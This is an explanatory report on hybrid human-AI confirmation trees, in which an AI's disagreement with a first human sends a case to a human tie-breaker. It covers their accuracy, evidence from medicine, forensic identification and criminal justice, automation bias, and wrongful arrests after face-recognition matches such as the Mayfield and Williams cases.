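# Human-AI decisions with a human tie-breaker in medicine, forensics and criminal justice: accountability, choice of tie-breaker and audit

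## How the procedure works and how accurate it has been

A hybrid confirmation tree is a procedure for making yes-or-no decisions with one AI system and one or two people. A first human and the AI judge the same case independently. If their answers match, that answer is the decision. If they differ, a second human, the tie-breaker, decides. In *Confirmation trees*, Andersen, Analytis and colleagues (2023) proposed the procedure as a way to use expert-level algorithms while leaving people in control, and tried it on diagnosing skin lesions. Overlapping groups of researchers have since applied it to data on colonoscopy, faked videos and predictions of whether offenders will be rearrested.

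Suppose a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole and calls it benign. Separately, an image classifier assigns the same photograph a probability of melanoma, and the clinic counts anything above a chosen threshold as positive. If the probability is below the threshold, the patient goes home and only one doctor has looked at the mole. If it is above, a second dermatologist examines the photograph and decides. Because there are only two possible answers, this tie-breaker always agrees with either the first doctor or the classifier. Every final decision therefore matches the answer of at least one human, and the AI can never overrule two people. The procedure's weak point is the agreed error, a case that the first human and the AI get wrong in the same way, because nobody else reviews it.

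Most AI systems that support experts instead use an arrangement called AI-as-advisor, in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. This needs only one person per case, but that person has to know when to trust the recommendation. People are not very good at this, and they reject some correct advice and accept some wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews such research, reports that showing AI predictions to radiologists did not improve their average performance in a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

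The human-only procedure closest to the hybrid confirmation tree is a three-person majority vote taken in sequence. Two people judge the case, and a third joins only if they disagree. The hybrid confirmation tree replaces the second person with an AI. Breast screening in the UK already uses something like the human-only version. Two readers assess each mammogram, and one person or a panel settles any disagreement in a review called arbitration.

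### Accuracy and cost on paper

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out how often the procedure should be right. Let $p_H$ be the probability that a human judges a case correctly and $p_M$ the probability that the AI does. Assume that all humans are equally accurate and that nobody's errors depend on anybody else's. The final decision is correct if the first human and the AI are both right, if the first human is right and the tie-breaker backs them against a mistaken AI, or if the first human is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with a correct AI. Adding the three probabilities gives

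$$\text{accuracy} = p_M p_H + (1-p_M)\,p_H^2 + p_M(1-p_H)\,p_H.$$

The middle term has a square because the first human and the tie-breaker must both be right.

The cost is the average number of humans per case. One person always takes part, and a second joins whenever the first human and the AI differ, so

$$\text{cost} = 2 - [p_H p_M + (1-p_H)(1-p_M)].$$

Suppose that humans are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. The three terms are then 0.680, 0.096 and 0.136, which give the tree an accuracy of 0.912. The first human and the AI disagree in 29% of cases (the disagreement rate), so the tree uses an average of 1.29 humans per case. A majority vote among three such humans has an accuracy of 0.896 and uses an average of 2.32, because the third is needed only when the first two disagree. The tree is slightly more accurate here and uses 44% less human labour. It still gets 8.8% of cases wrong.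 The first human and the AI agree on the wrong answer in 3% of all cases, and the tie-breaker makes a mistake in the other 5.8%.

The accuracy formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_H^2 + 2p_H(1-p_H)p_M.$$

The AI affects the outcome only when one human would get the case right and the other would get it wrong, which is 32% of cases in the example. The tree therefore beats the three-person majority vote exactly when the AI is more accurate than the average human, and it beats a single human whenever the AI is better than a coin flip. These results assume that errors are independent. The benefit shrinks if errors are correlated, meaning that two judges make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

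A similar formula covers AI-as-advisor. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. Let $h$ be the probability that someone who disagrees with correct advice adopts it, and $f$ the probability that they adopt wrong advice. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p_H p_M + p_H(1-p_M)(1-f) + (1-p_H)p_M h.$$

The only change from the tree is that $1-f$ and $h$ replace the tie-breaker's accuracy. The person being advised therefore needs to be good at judging advice rather than the case itself, which is the tie-breaker's task. Someone who resists wrong advice 80% of the time but accepts correct advice only half the time would reach 0.861 in the running example, compared with 0.912 for the tree. A person who could reliably tell good advice from bad would do better than the tree and cost less.

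### Tests on existing data

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues used six published datasets in which many people had judged the same cases and the correct answer (the ground truth) was available. The ground truth came from later or better evidence, such as laboratory examination of tissue for the skin lesions. For each case, the researchers formed every ordered pair of humans and compared the first person's answer with the AI's. If the two answers matched, that answer was final, and otherwise the second person's answer was. The researchers averaged the results over all pairs and cases, then did the same for majority votes among three humans.

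| Dataset | Cases | People | Gain over majority vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, dermoscope images | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 |
| Skin lesions, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 laypeople | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 laypeople | 2.3 |
| Geopolitics, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 laypeople | 10.4 |
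| Geopolitics, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 laypeople | 4.5 |

The tree was more accurate than the majority vote on all six datasets and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes among 15 people. These figures use the threshold that gave the tree its best accuracy on each dataset, which might have exaggerated its advantage, but the differences stayed stable when the researchers chose the threshold on one part of the data and measured accuracy on the rest.

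Few organisations ask three people to vote, though, and a hospital or court is more likely to consider using AI as an adviser. *Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with that arrangement, using ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The original experiments had collected answers both with and without AI advice. Berger and colleagues built the tree from the unaided answers and compared its accuracy with that of the people who had received advice. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second human in 20% to 49% of cases, so unlike switching from a majority vote, switching from AI advice to the tree requires extra labour.

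Four of the datasets included conditions, 16 in all, in which the AI adviser also gave reasons for its answer or highlighted the evidence. The tree was still more accurate than using the AI as an adviser in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided humans were right 51% of the time, and a tie-breaker who is close to guessing adds very little.

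When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised humans, who often stuck to their own wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advised humans and 17.2 points less accurate than humans with no AI. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those gaps stayed fixed, which they probably wouldn't exactly, the tree's advantage over AI-as-advisor would vanish once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. In one dataset, from an experiment on true and false news headlines, an early version of ChatGPT scored close to that, at 52%. The tree's estimated lead there was 3 points, with an interval from 4 points behind to 10 ahead.

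These results may not carry over fully to a clinic or a court, because both studies recombine old judgements made outside the procedure. The "first humans" did not know that a machine would check their answers, and the "tie-breakers" did not know that anyone had disagreed. Reanalysis therefore can't capture two possible effects of using the procedure. A radiologist who expects a second look might take less care, or more, and a tie-breaker who spends all day on disputed cases will see a harder and more unusual mix than the people in these datasets did.

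Many of the judgements also came from amateurs. Doctors supplied about 30% of the judgements in *Beyond AI advice* and about 40% of those in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. Members of the public, whom the original researchers mostly recruited online, supplied the rest, including every judgement about deepfakes and rearrest. Only the medical results might therefore reflect how professionals decide, and even those doctors were completing a research task rather than making decisions about patients in their care.

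### Why not use the AI alone?

In the running example the tree (0.912) is more accurate than the AI (0.85), but in all six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree* the AI alone was more accurate than the tree. This was true even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than a single person. The example assumes that errors are independent, in which case, with humans at 80%, the tree would beat any AI with an accuracy below about 94%. Real judges tend to get the same cases wrong. When Berger and colleagues added the observed correlations to their model, it correctly predicted that the tree would be more accurate than the majority vote and less accurate than the AI in all six datasets.

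Results vary on whether the procedure is more accurate than the AI alone. *Confirmation trees* reported that it beat both the dermatologists and the AI on skin lesions. Berger, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *In search for complementarity*, found that it could beat the AI when the humans were highly skilled. In *Beyond AI advice*, it beat the AI on some of the ten datasets, generally those where the AI was weak or the task was easy for people. Larger groups that mix humans and AI systems can do better still. A 2025 study by Zöller, Berger and colleagues covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written patient cases. According to the science news service idw, it found that mixed groups were more accurate than either humans or AI systems alone, because the two made different errors.

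Still, human-AI combinations usually do worse than the better partner alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on such combinations. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average but fell 0.23 short of the better partner. Where the AI was the stronger partner, adding a human made the result worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from a forecasting tournament about business ventures. It combined judgements that humans and AI had made independently, and none of the pairings it examined beat the best model.

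Better AI makes the problem worse. Set $p_M = 1$, a perfect AI, and the tree's accuracy becomes

$$1-(1-p_H)^2,$$

which is 0.96 for humans at 80%. In the remaining 4% of cases the first human disagrees with the AI, the tie-breaker makes the same mistake as the first human, and two people overrule a correct machine. An AI with 99% accuracy would bring the tree to about 0.957, with more than four times as many errors as the AI would make by itself. Several of the AI systems in these studies were modest even when the data were new. One was a regression on two facts about the defendant, and the ForecastBench entry was a language model from June 2024. With stronger systems the gap between the tree and the AI alone should widen unless the humans improve too.

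One accuracy argument for keeping the humans anyway is that they limit the loss if the AI performs worse in use than in testing. If an AI that scored 85% in testing drops to 50% in use, say because a hospital has bought a new scanner, a clinic relying on it alone also drops to 50%. The tree drops only to 80% if its humans are each 80% accurate and all errors are independent. This protection is useful when nobody can be sure how the AI will perform on next year's cases, but it becomes less useful as evidence of the AI's reliability builds up. If the AI is wrong more often than right, the tree is also less accurate than one human working alone.

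So the case for the procedure over the AI alone rests largely on accountability, law and trust. Accountability here means the duty to explain a decision and accept the consequences, whether or not a court could impose them. It is broader than liability, which is the legal responsibility to compensate for harm. Berger and colleagues point out that people prefer human judgement when a decision has serious personal or ethical consequences, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act treat accountability as essential. They conclude that the tree "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability". This seems too strong, because the structure guarantees only that some human gave the same answer as the final decision. Whether that person had the authority to decide, could explain the answer or would bear the consequences depends on the institution using the tree.

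### Medicine, forensic identification and criminal justice

Those questions have different answers in the three settings where the procedure looks most tempting. Medicine has by far the best evidence, and breast screening comes closest to a working example. The decision there is whether to recall a woman for further tests. In the UK two readers assess each scan separately, though Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* notes that the second may know what the first decided. Two linked papers in March 2026 compared pairs of human readers with one human plus Google's AI. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that in a review of mammograms from 125,000 women the AI found more cancers with fewer false positives. It also reports that disagreements between a human and the AI needed a third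 expert more often than disagreements between two radiologists. Part of that research, described in cancer.fr's *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, included arbitration and used the records of 50,000 women from two screening centres.

A much larger British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether AI can replace one of the two readers, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will still read every scan, and that fewer than 1% of mammograms show signs of cancer. A reader who called every scan clear would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every cancer. Screening programmes therefore track sensitivity, the share of true cancers that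 readers call positive, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they call negative. A single accuracy figure, like $p_H$ in the formulas above, doesn't separate the two. *The hybrid confirmation tree* used skin-lesion photographs of which 20% were melanomas, so its conditions were very different from those of screening.

Forensic identification means deciding whether a trace belongs to a particular person or source, for example by comparing a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's, or a face on security footage with a photograph. Laboratories often have a second examiner check the first one's conclusion, so the tree would fit existing practice. But none of the datasets in either study involves comparing fingerprints, faces or any other trace. The closest is a set of 54 videos, half of them deepfakes, judged by laypeople and by an algorithm that had won a public detection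 contest. The tree beat AI-as-advisor there by 4.6 points, but 54 videos is a small sample, and deciding whether a video is genuine is a different task from deciding whose face is in it. In real casework, the true source of a trace often never becomes known with certainty, so errors can go unnoticed for years.

In criminal justice, judges and parole boards estimate the risk that a defendant or prisoner will offend again, and in many places a statistical tool gives them a score. Both studies tested this kind of prediction. *The hybrid confirmation tree* used 1,000 case files from COMPAS, a risk-assessment dataset from the United States, and laypeople predicted rearrest within two years. The AI was a regression on age and number of prior offences, and the gain was the smallest of the six datasets. *Beyond AI advice* used 1,983 offender profiles from Pennsylvania and a model that predicted rearrest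 within three years with 67% accuracy. The tree beat AI-as-advisor by 5.8 points on these profiles, one of its better results, and needed a second person in 38% of cases.

Both results call for caution. No judge took part, and the participants worked from short written descriptions, with no hearing and no lawyer to contest anything. Rearrest is also a weaker ground truth than a biopsy, because it depends on where the police look as well as on what people do, and nobody can observe whether a person who stayed in prison would have offended outside it. An AI that is right two times in three is also wrong about a third of the people it assesses. In the pooled data, when the AI was wrong, the tree did worse than a human with or without advice.

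## Keeping the human's first judgement independent of the AI

The accuracy figures for the hybrid confirmation tree all come from people who answered without seeing any AI output. If the first human's answer partly copies the AI's, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, and some cases that needed a second opinion never reach the tie-breaker. In the running example, humans are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. Suppose the first human sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in three-quarters of the cases where they would have disagreed. Agreed errors rise from 3% of cases to 12%, and accuracy drops from 0.912 to 0.866, barely better than the AI alone. The disagreement rate falls from 29% to about 7%, so a manager who watched only the workload might think the system was improving.

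A person's first judgement can lose its independence because the AI's answer appears too early, because the AI selects what the person looks at, or because long use of AI has changed how the person judges. Independence is hardest to protect in police searches for a face or a fingerprint, because the computer also selects the suspect.

### When the AI's answer comes first

People who see a suggestion before deciding tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the related habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system,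 but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

All of these radiologists saw the suggestion first, so the experiment shows how strongly it can influence them, but not how much a different order would reduce that influence. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) varied the order in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They asked laypeople to predict whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw a risk tool's prediction at the start, while others made their own prediction, then saw the tool's and could revise. They found no sign that people anchored on the tool. This is a useful counterexample, but it is weak evidence about how a judge would behave because most judgements took under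 ten seconds.

A later experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, either from the start or after entering a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. That reluctance could be a real drawback in an ordinary clinic, but it matters much less in a hybrid confirmation tree, because the procedure brings in the second human whether or not the first one wants help.

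Newer work mostly supports having the human judge before seeing the AI's output. *First Impressions* (2026) tested the order in which shoppers saw an AI summary and user reviews. Shoppers' attitudes and intention to buy followed the sources more closely when the summary came first, with regression coefficients of 0.25 and 0.22. The order strongly affected the AI summary's influence but not that of the reviews, though shopping is very different from diagnosis. In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared experts' unaided estimates from tissue images with their estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. In their final answers, the experts gave their own earlier estimates only marginally more weight than the AI's, and the AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure.

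So asking people to form an opinion first is not enough if they can change it afterwards. How much they change it varies a lot. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The pathologists, by contrast, were making numerical estimates, which are easier to shift than yes-or-no answers.

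The safeguard is to lock the first judgement. The software shows the case without any AI output, records the first human's answer with the time, and only then compares it with the AI's. The first human can't edit the answer afterwards. If new information arrives, such as an earlier scan, they add a second entry and the original stays on file. They don't need to see the AI's output, since the tree uses only the comparison. Locking also makes any influence easier to detect. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) gives this as a reason for showing a recommendation after an initial choice. If the recommendation comes first and the person gives the same answer, nobody can tell whether they would have given it anyway.

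### When the AI chooses where people look

Hiding the AI's answer does little to keep the human's first judgement independent if the AI has already ordered or marked the cases. For example, if a radiologist knows that the hospital's software moves suspicious scans to the top of the reading list, they can infer something from a scan's position even when its score is hidden. Marks on an image influence the radiologist more directly, because they draw attention to some places and away from others, and the radiologist can take the lack of a mark as reassurance.

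Researchers noticed this with older breast-screening software, which marked possible cancers on mammograms. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output*, studied cancers the software had failed to mark. People who read these mammograms with the software's output missed more of the cancers than people who read them without it.

Fingerprint databases allow a cleaner test, because the computer returns a ranked list and researchers can change the ranking. In *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, moving the true match up or down each list. Examiners missed the match more often in some positions than in others, and their false identifications clustered near the top, even when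 the correct print was further down. They had apparently learned that matches were usually near the top, which is sensible on average but means that the computer's ranking influenced their judgement.

The first human should therefore receive the same raw case as the AI, in an order that carries no information. For scans, this means showing them without AI marks and shuffling the reading list, at least among cases of equal urgency. Where a list of candidates is unavoidable, a laboratory can remove the scores and randomise the order, but the list will still contain the same candidates.

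### When people get used to AI

The evidence on habit is newer and more disputed. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can highlight them on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed when the AI was off. Four Polish centres had introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date of the procedure. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

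The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for other factors, the researchers still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced. They attributed this to doctors who had become used to the AI paying less attention, or taking less responsibility, when they worked without it.

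The main objection is that the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. It compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so fatigue or rushed procedures might explain the drop. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose skill within three months. AI-assisted procedures in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was higher than for unaided procedures at the time but lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Either the doctors' skills had declined enough to cancel out the AI's help, or the patients or the workload had changed. The study is a reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how quickly skills fade or whether they come back.

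Research outside medicine suggests something similar. Berger and colleagues cite evidence that relying on GPS slows people's learning of a place, and early studies in education in which students used AI as a crutch. They also cite a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues in which people got better results when they tried to find a solution themselves before using AI. If that holds for experts, the tree has an advantage over AI-as-advisor, because the first human practises on every case.

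That advantage disappears if the same person uses AI advice for the rest of the week. A clinic could schedule regular sessions without AI and track each reader's unaided accuracy. Telling the first human about every disagreement with the AI might help them learn from their mistakes, but it might also teach them to guess the AI's answer and match it to avoid disagreements. Feedback based on the ground truth, such as a biopsy result, carries less of that risk.

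### Why searching a database is different

A dermatologist and a classifier can look at the same mole separately, but in a police face search the examiner compares faces after the computer has selected them. The examiner submits a probe image, such as a face from a security camera, and the system turns it into a numerical template. The system compares this template with those of stored photographs, gives each a similarity score, and returns the highest-scoring people. The examiner then compares the probe with these faces, which were picked because they resemble it. Fingerprint searches work the same way.

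Large databases make this worse. Suppose one person in ten million has, by chance, a finger that matches a smudged print about as well as the true source does. If detectives find a suspect through a witness or a phone record, such a coincidence is very unlikely. But the FBI's criminal fingerprint file held prints from more than 67 million people by 2011, so a search of it would turn up six or seven innocent people who fit equally well. The examiner's comparison would be hardest if the true source wasn't in the file, because every candidate would be wrong but some would still match well.

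### The Mayfield case

The best-documented example is the case of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent copies abroad through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the main source for what followed.

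The FBI ran one of the prints through its database, which returned 20 candidates. An examiner compared them side by side with the Madrid print and decided that it was Mayfield's. By 19 March, a second examiner had verified the identification and a unit chief had reviewed it and agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. It found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

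On 13 April the Spanish National Police reported that their own comparison of the print with Mayfield's was negative. This disagreement should have stopped the process, but the FBI laboratory didn't re-examine the print. Instead, it sent an examiner to Madrid, who met the Spanish police on 21 April and brought enlarged images to defend the identification. On 6 May, after journalists had asked about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness. On 19 May a court-appointed fingerprint expert also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. A judge released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody, and the FBI later apologised.

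Four experts had agreed with the search result, so another confirmation would not obviously have helped. The Inspector General found several causes of the error. Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the Madrid print. Many of the ridge endings and forks that the examiners relied on also appear in Daoud's prints, but other features they relied on do not. After seeing Mayfield's clear print, the examiners had reinterpreted unclear parts of the Madrid print to fit it, which the Inspector General called circular reasoning. They also dismissed a mismatched area at the upper left as the result of a second touch.

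Knowledge about Mayfield made the error harder to correct. The examiners first matched the print before they knew his religion. But ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* reported that one of them later admitted the laboratory might have revisited the match more sceptically if the person identified had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing-machine adverts.

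Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) based a small experiment on the case, reported in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier, and said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Four of the five changed their answer, even though the prints were the same. The sample was tiny, and the story was an unusually strong hint.

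FBI examiners now have to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) links this change partly to the findings about circular reasoning. The rule is one way to lock the first judgement. An examiner can still be wrong about whether two prints match, but can no longer find new features in the blurred print after seeing the clear one without the record showing it. The Inspector General also recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first one decided, and the laboratory had written procedures for it by 2011.

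### Arrests after face recognition

The same problem arises in face recognition, where the people checking matches have less training and often work with worse images. After a search wrongly pointed to Robert Williams as the suspect in a shop theft, Detroit police put his photograph in a lineup. They showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video of the theft but had not seen it in person, and she picked Williams. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

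The lineup did not independently confirm the system's match, even though the witness picked the same man. The system had selected Williams because he resembled the thief on the video, and the other photographs in a lineup usually show people who resemble the suspect. An innocent person found by such a search is therefore likely to look more like the real culprit than anyone else in the lineup, so even a witness with a good memory may wrongly pick him.

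The city settled with Williams in June 2024 and paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the rules that the police agreed to follow:

- Officers can request a search only when investigating serious violent crimes or first-degree home invasion, and examiners must reject unsuitable images.
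- A second examiner and a supervisor must corroborate a lead, and all three sign it.
- The lead report must describe any flaws in the probe image and state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. It must go with any warrant request.
- A face match plus a lineup identification is not enough for an arrest. Police need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Police can't hold a photo lineup on the basis of a face match alone, and the lineup can't contain an image from the face recognition search.
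- The officer who presents the photographs must not know who the suspect is, and must show them one at a time to someone who saw the suspect in person.

The settlement also requires an audit of arrests and warrants that followed searches from 2017 to 2023, and the court can enforce the terms for four years.

The ban on arrests from a match plus a lineup directly addresses the false confirmation in Williams's case. The three signatures are less convincing. In a statement to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department described its policy as having "three independent sign offs", but the rules for running a search don't require the second examiner or the supervisor to judge the images without knowing the first examiner's choice. The extra signatures can therefore make more people responsible without adding an independent judgement. The FBI's reviewers approved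 the Mayfield match in the same way, knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

Other departments had already told officers to treat a match as no more than a lead, and that hasn't prevented arrests. Robert Dillon, of Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over one of them. The allegations below come from his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), published by the American Civil Liberties Union. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, and another agency apparently used those photographs for its search. A sergeant at that agency reported that Dillon was a "93% match".

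That figure is a similarity score, not a 93% probability that the man was Dillon. The investigating officer nonetheless told Dillon by phone that he was convinced, then ordered a photo lineup for the restaurant's manager, who had been busy that night and hadn't seen all of the man's behaviour. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. She had also called the culprit a regular customer, which Dillon was unlikely to be given where he lived. A check of number-plate cameras found no trace of his vehicles in the county. According to the complaint, the warrant application left out both facts but mentioned that the manager had picked the same man as the software. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

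The local police policy described results as "strictly investigative leads" and required the agency to make its own identification, but did not specify what evidence would count. An officer could easily believe that the lineup had met this requirement.

Several more cases became public in 2025 and 2026. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody after her arrest in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, though part of that time was for alleged probation violations in Tennessee. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports her lawyers' claim that software used by a neighbouring police force linked her social media photograph to a fake identity card, and that a Fargo detective then sought the arrest warrant without investigating properly. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after producing bank records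 that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and sued for $10 million in September 2026.

A federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that Alain Vizcay Osorio could continue his suit against a detective who allegedly relied only on a face match. Osorio had shown that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), his complaint also cites a department policy that allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a Reno officer testified in January 2026 that he had needed corroboration to arrest a man named Killinger and had none.

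The case of Kimberlee Williams, which became public in April 2026, shows how a human check can seem to confirm an AI's suggestion without being independent of it. An ACLU (2026) letter quotes a memo in which a bank investigator wrote that face recognition software had suggested Williams as the suspect, and that comparing arrest photographs with the bank's footage then "resulted in the identification of Williams". The software had suggested her because of a resemblance, so the comparison was almost certain to find one.

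According to Dillon's complaint, there have been 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because others may not have come to light and nobody has a reliable count of all the searches that led to arrests. But they show that the same failure has happened in different cities with different officers and software.

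### Can a confirmation procedure work here?

Applying the hybrid confirmation tree directly to search results would make innocent people more likely to be falsely matched. Suppose a search wrongly returns someone, and that result counts as the AI's vote for a match. Suppose also that each examiner would mistakenly call this a match 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The first examiner agrees with the AI in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, the tie-breaker sides with the AI 10% of the time. The innocent person is therefore declared a match in 19% of cases, compared with 10% if one examiner decided alone.

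Requiring both examiners to answer yes separately would cut that to 1%, but it would also lose true matches. If each examiner recognises 90% of them, the two-person rule keeps 81%, while the tree keeps 99%. For a decision that can put someone in jail, the stricter rule seems much easier to defend. It also uses the search only as a reason to look at someone and leaves the examiners to decide whether they are the right person.

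The tree makes more sense when police found the suspect through other evidence, such as a witness who gave a name or a phone record that placed someone at the scene. An examiner can then compare the suspect's face or fingerprint with the trace and commit to an answer while an AI does the same comparison separately. The AI didn't choose this person, so its agreement adds some information. The examiner's and the AI's errors would still be correlated, because a blurred image is difficult for both, and a brother or cousin might fool both.

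Blind verification makes the two-person rule more credible, and there is decent evidence for it with fingerprints. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, including difficult non-matching pairs from database searches. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly excluded the true source in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. The researchers then checked each error against other examiners' separate answers to the same pair, which exposed every false match and most of the false exclusions. The examiners knew they were being studied, which might have made them more careful than usual.

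Blind verification in a forensic laboratory works only if the verifier can't infer the first examiner's conclusion. If verifiers receive only pairs that a colleague has called a match, they can guess the answer from being asked. A laboratory can prevent this by mixing in exclusions and pairs with known answers. The verifier should also analyse the trace before seeing the suspect's print. Even so, blinding only removes the influence of the first examiner. Both people still compare the trace with a print that a computer selected for its similarity, and if the resemblance is close enough, they can make the same mistake separately. The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, but that can't remove this risk either.

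Adding other candidates addresses the look-alike problem more directly. Wells, Wilford and Smalarz (2013), in *Forensic science testing*, proposed mixing the suspect's sample with "fillers", which are samples from people known to be innocent, and not telling the examiner which is which. If the suspect is innocent and five fillers are all as similar to the trace as the suspect's sample, an examiner who wrongly declares a match will choose the suspect only one time in six. The other five times, the examiner will choose a filler, and the laboratory will recognise the mistake immediately, even if it never learns who left the trace.

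The method depends on the fillers being similar enough to the trace, and after a database search they usually wouldn't be. The suspect is there because he resembled the trace more than almost anyone else among millions of people, so five ordinary fillers would look less like it. The fillers could instead come from a similar search of a database that can't contain the culprit, such as records of people who were in prison on the day of the crime. Examiners would find this comparison harder, and more of them would probably answer that they couldn't tell, which is often the correct answer when the image is poor.

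These steps do not replace other kinds of evidence. Bank records cleared Lipps, and Osorio showed that he had been somewhere else. In Dillon's case, the restaurant's ordering records might have identified the real customer, but according to his complaint the police never asked for them.

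## Which cases reach a second human

Once the first human and the AI have answered separately, the AI's threshold and the rule for what counts as settled determine whether a second human looks at the case. In the basic hybrid confirmation tree, any agreement settles a case, but an organisation can be stricter, for example by requiring a second human for every positive decision.

### What the threshold does

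At a threshold of 0, the AI calls every case positive. If the first human agrees, the decision is final. Otherwise the tie-breaker decides, so one human's positive answer is enough. At a threshold of 1, the AI calls every case negative, and the decision is positive only if both humans say so. Berger and colleagues compare the first extreme to a polyarchy, an organisation in which any one person can approve a proposal, and the second to a hierarchy, in which everyone must approve it.

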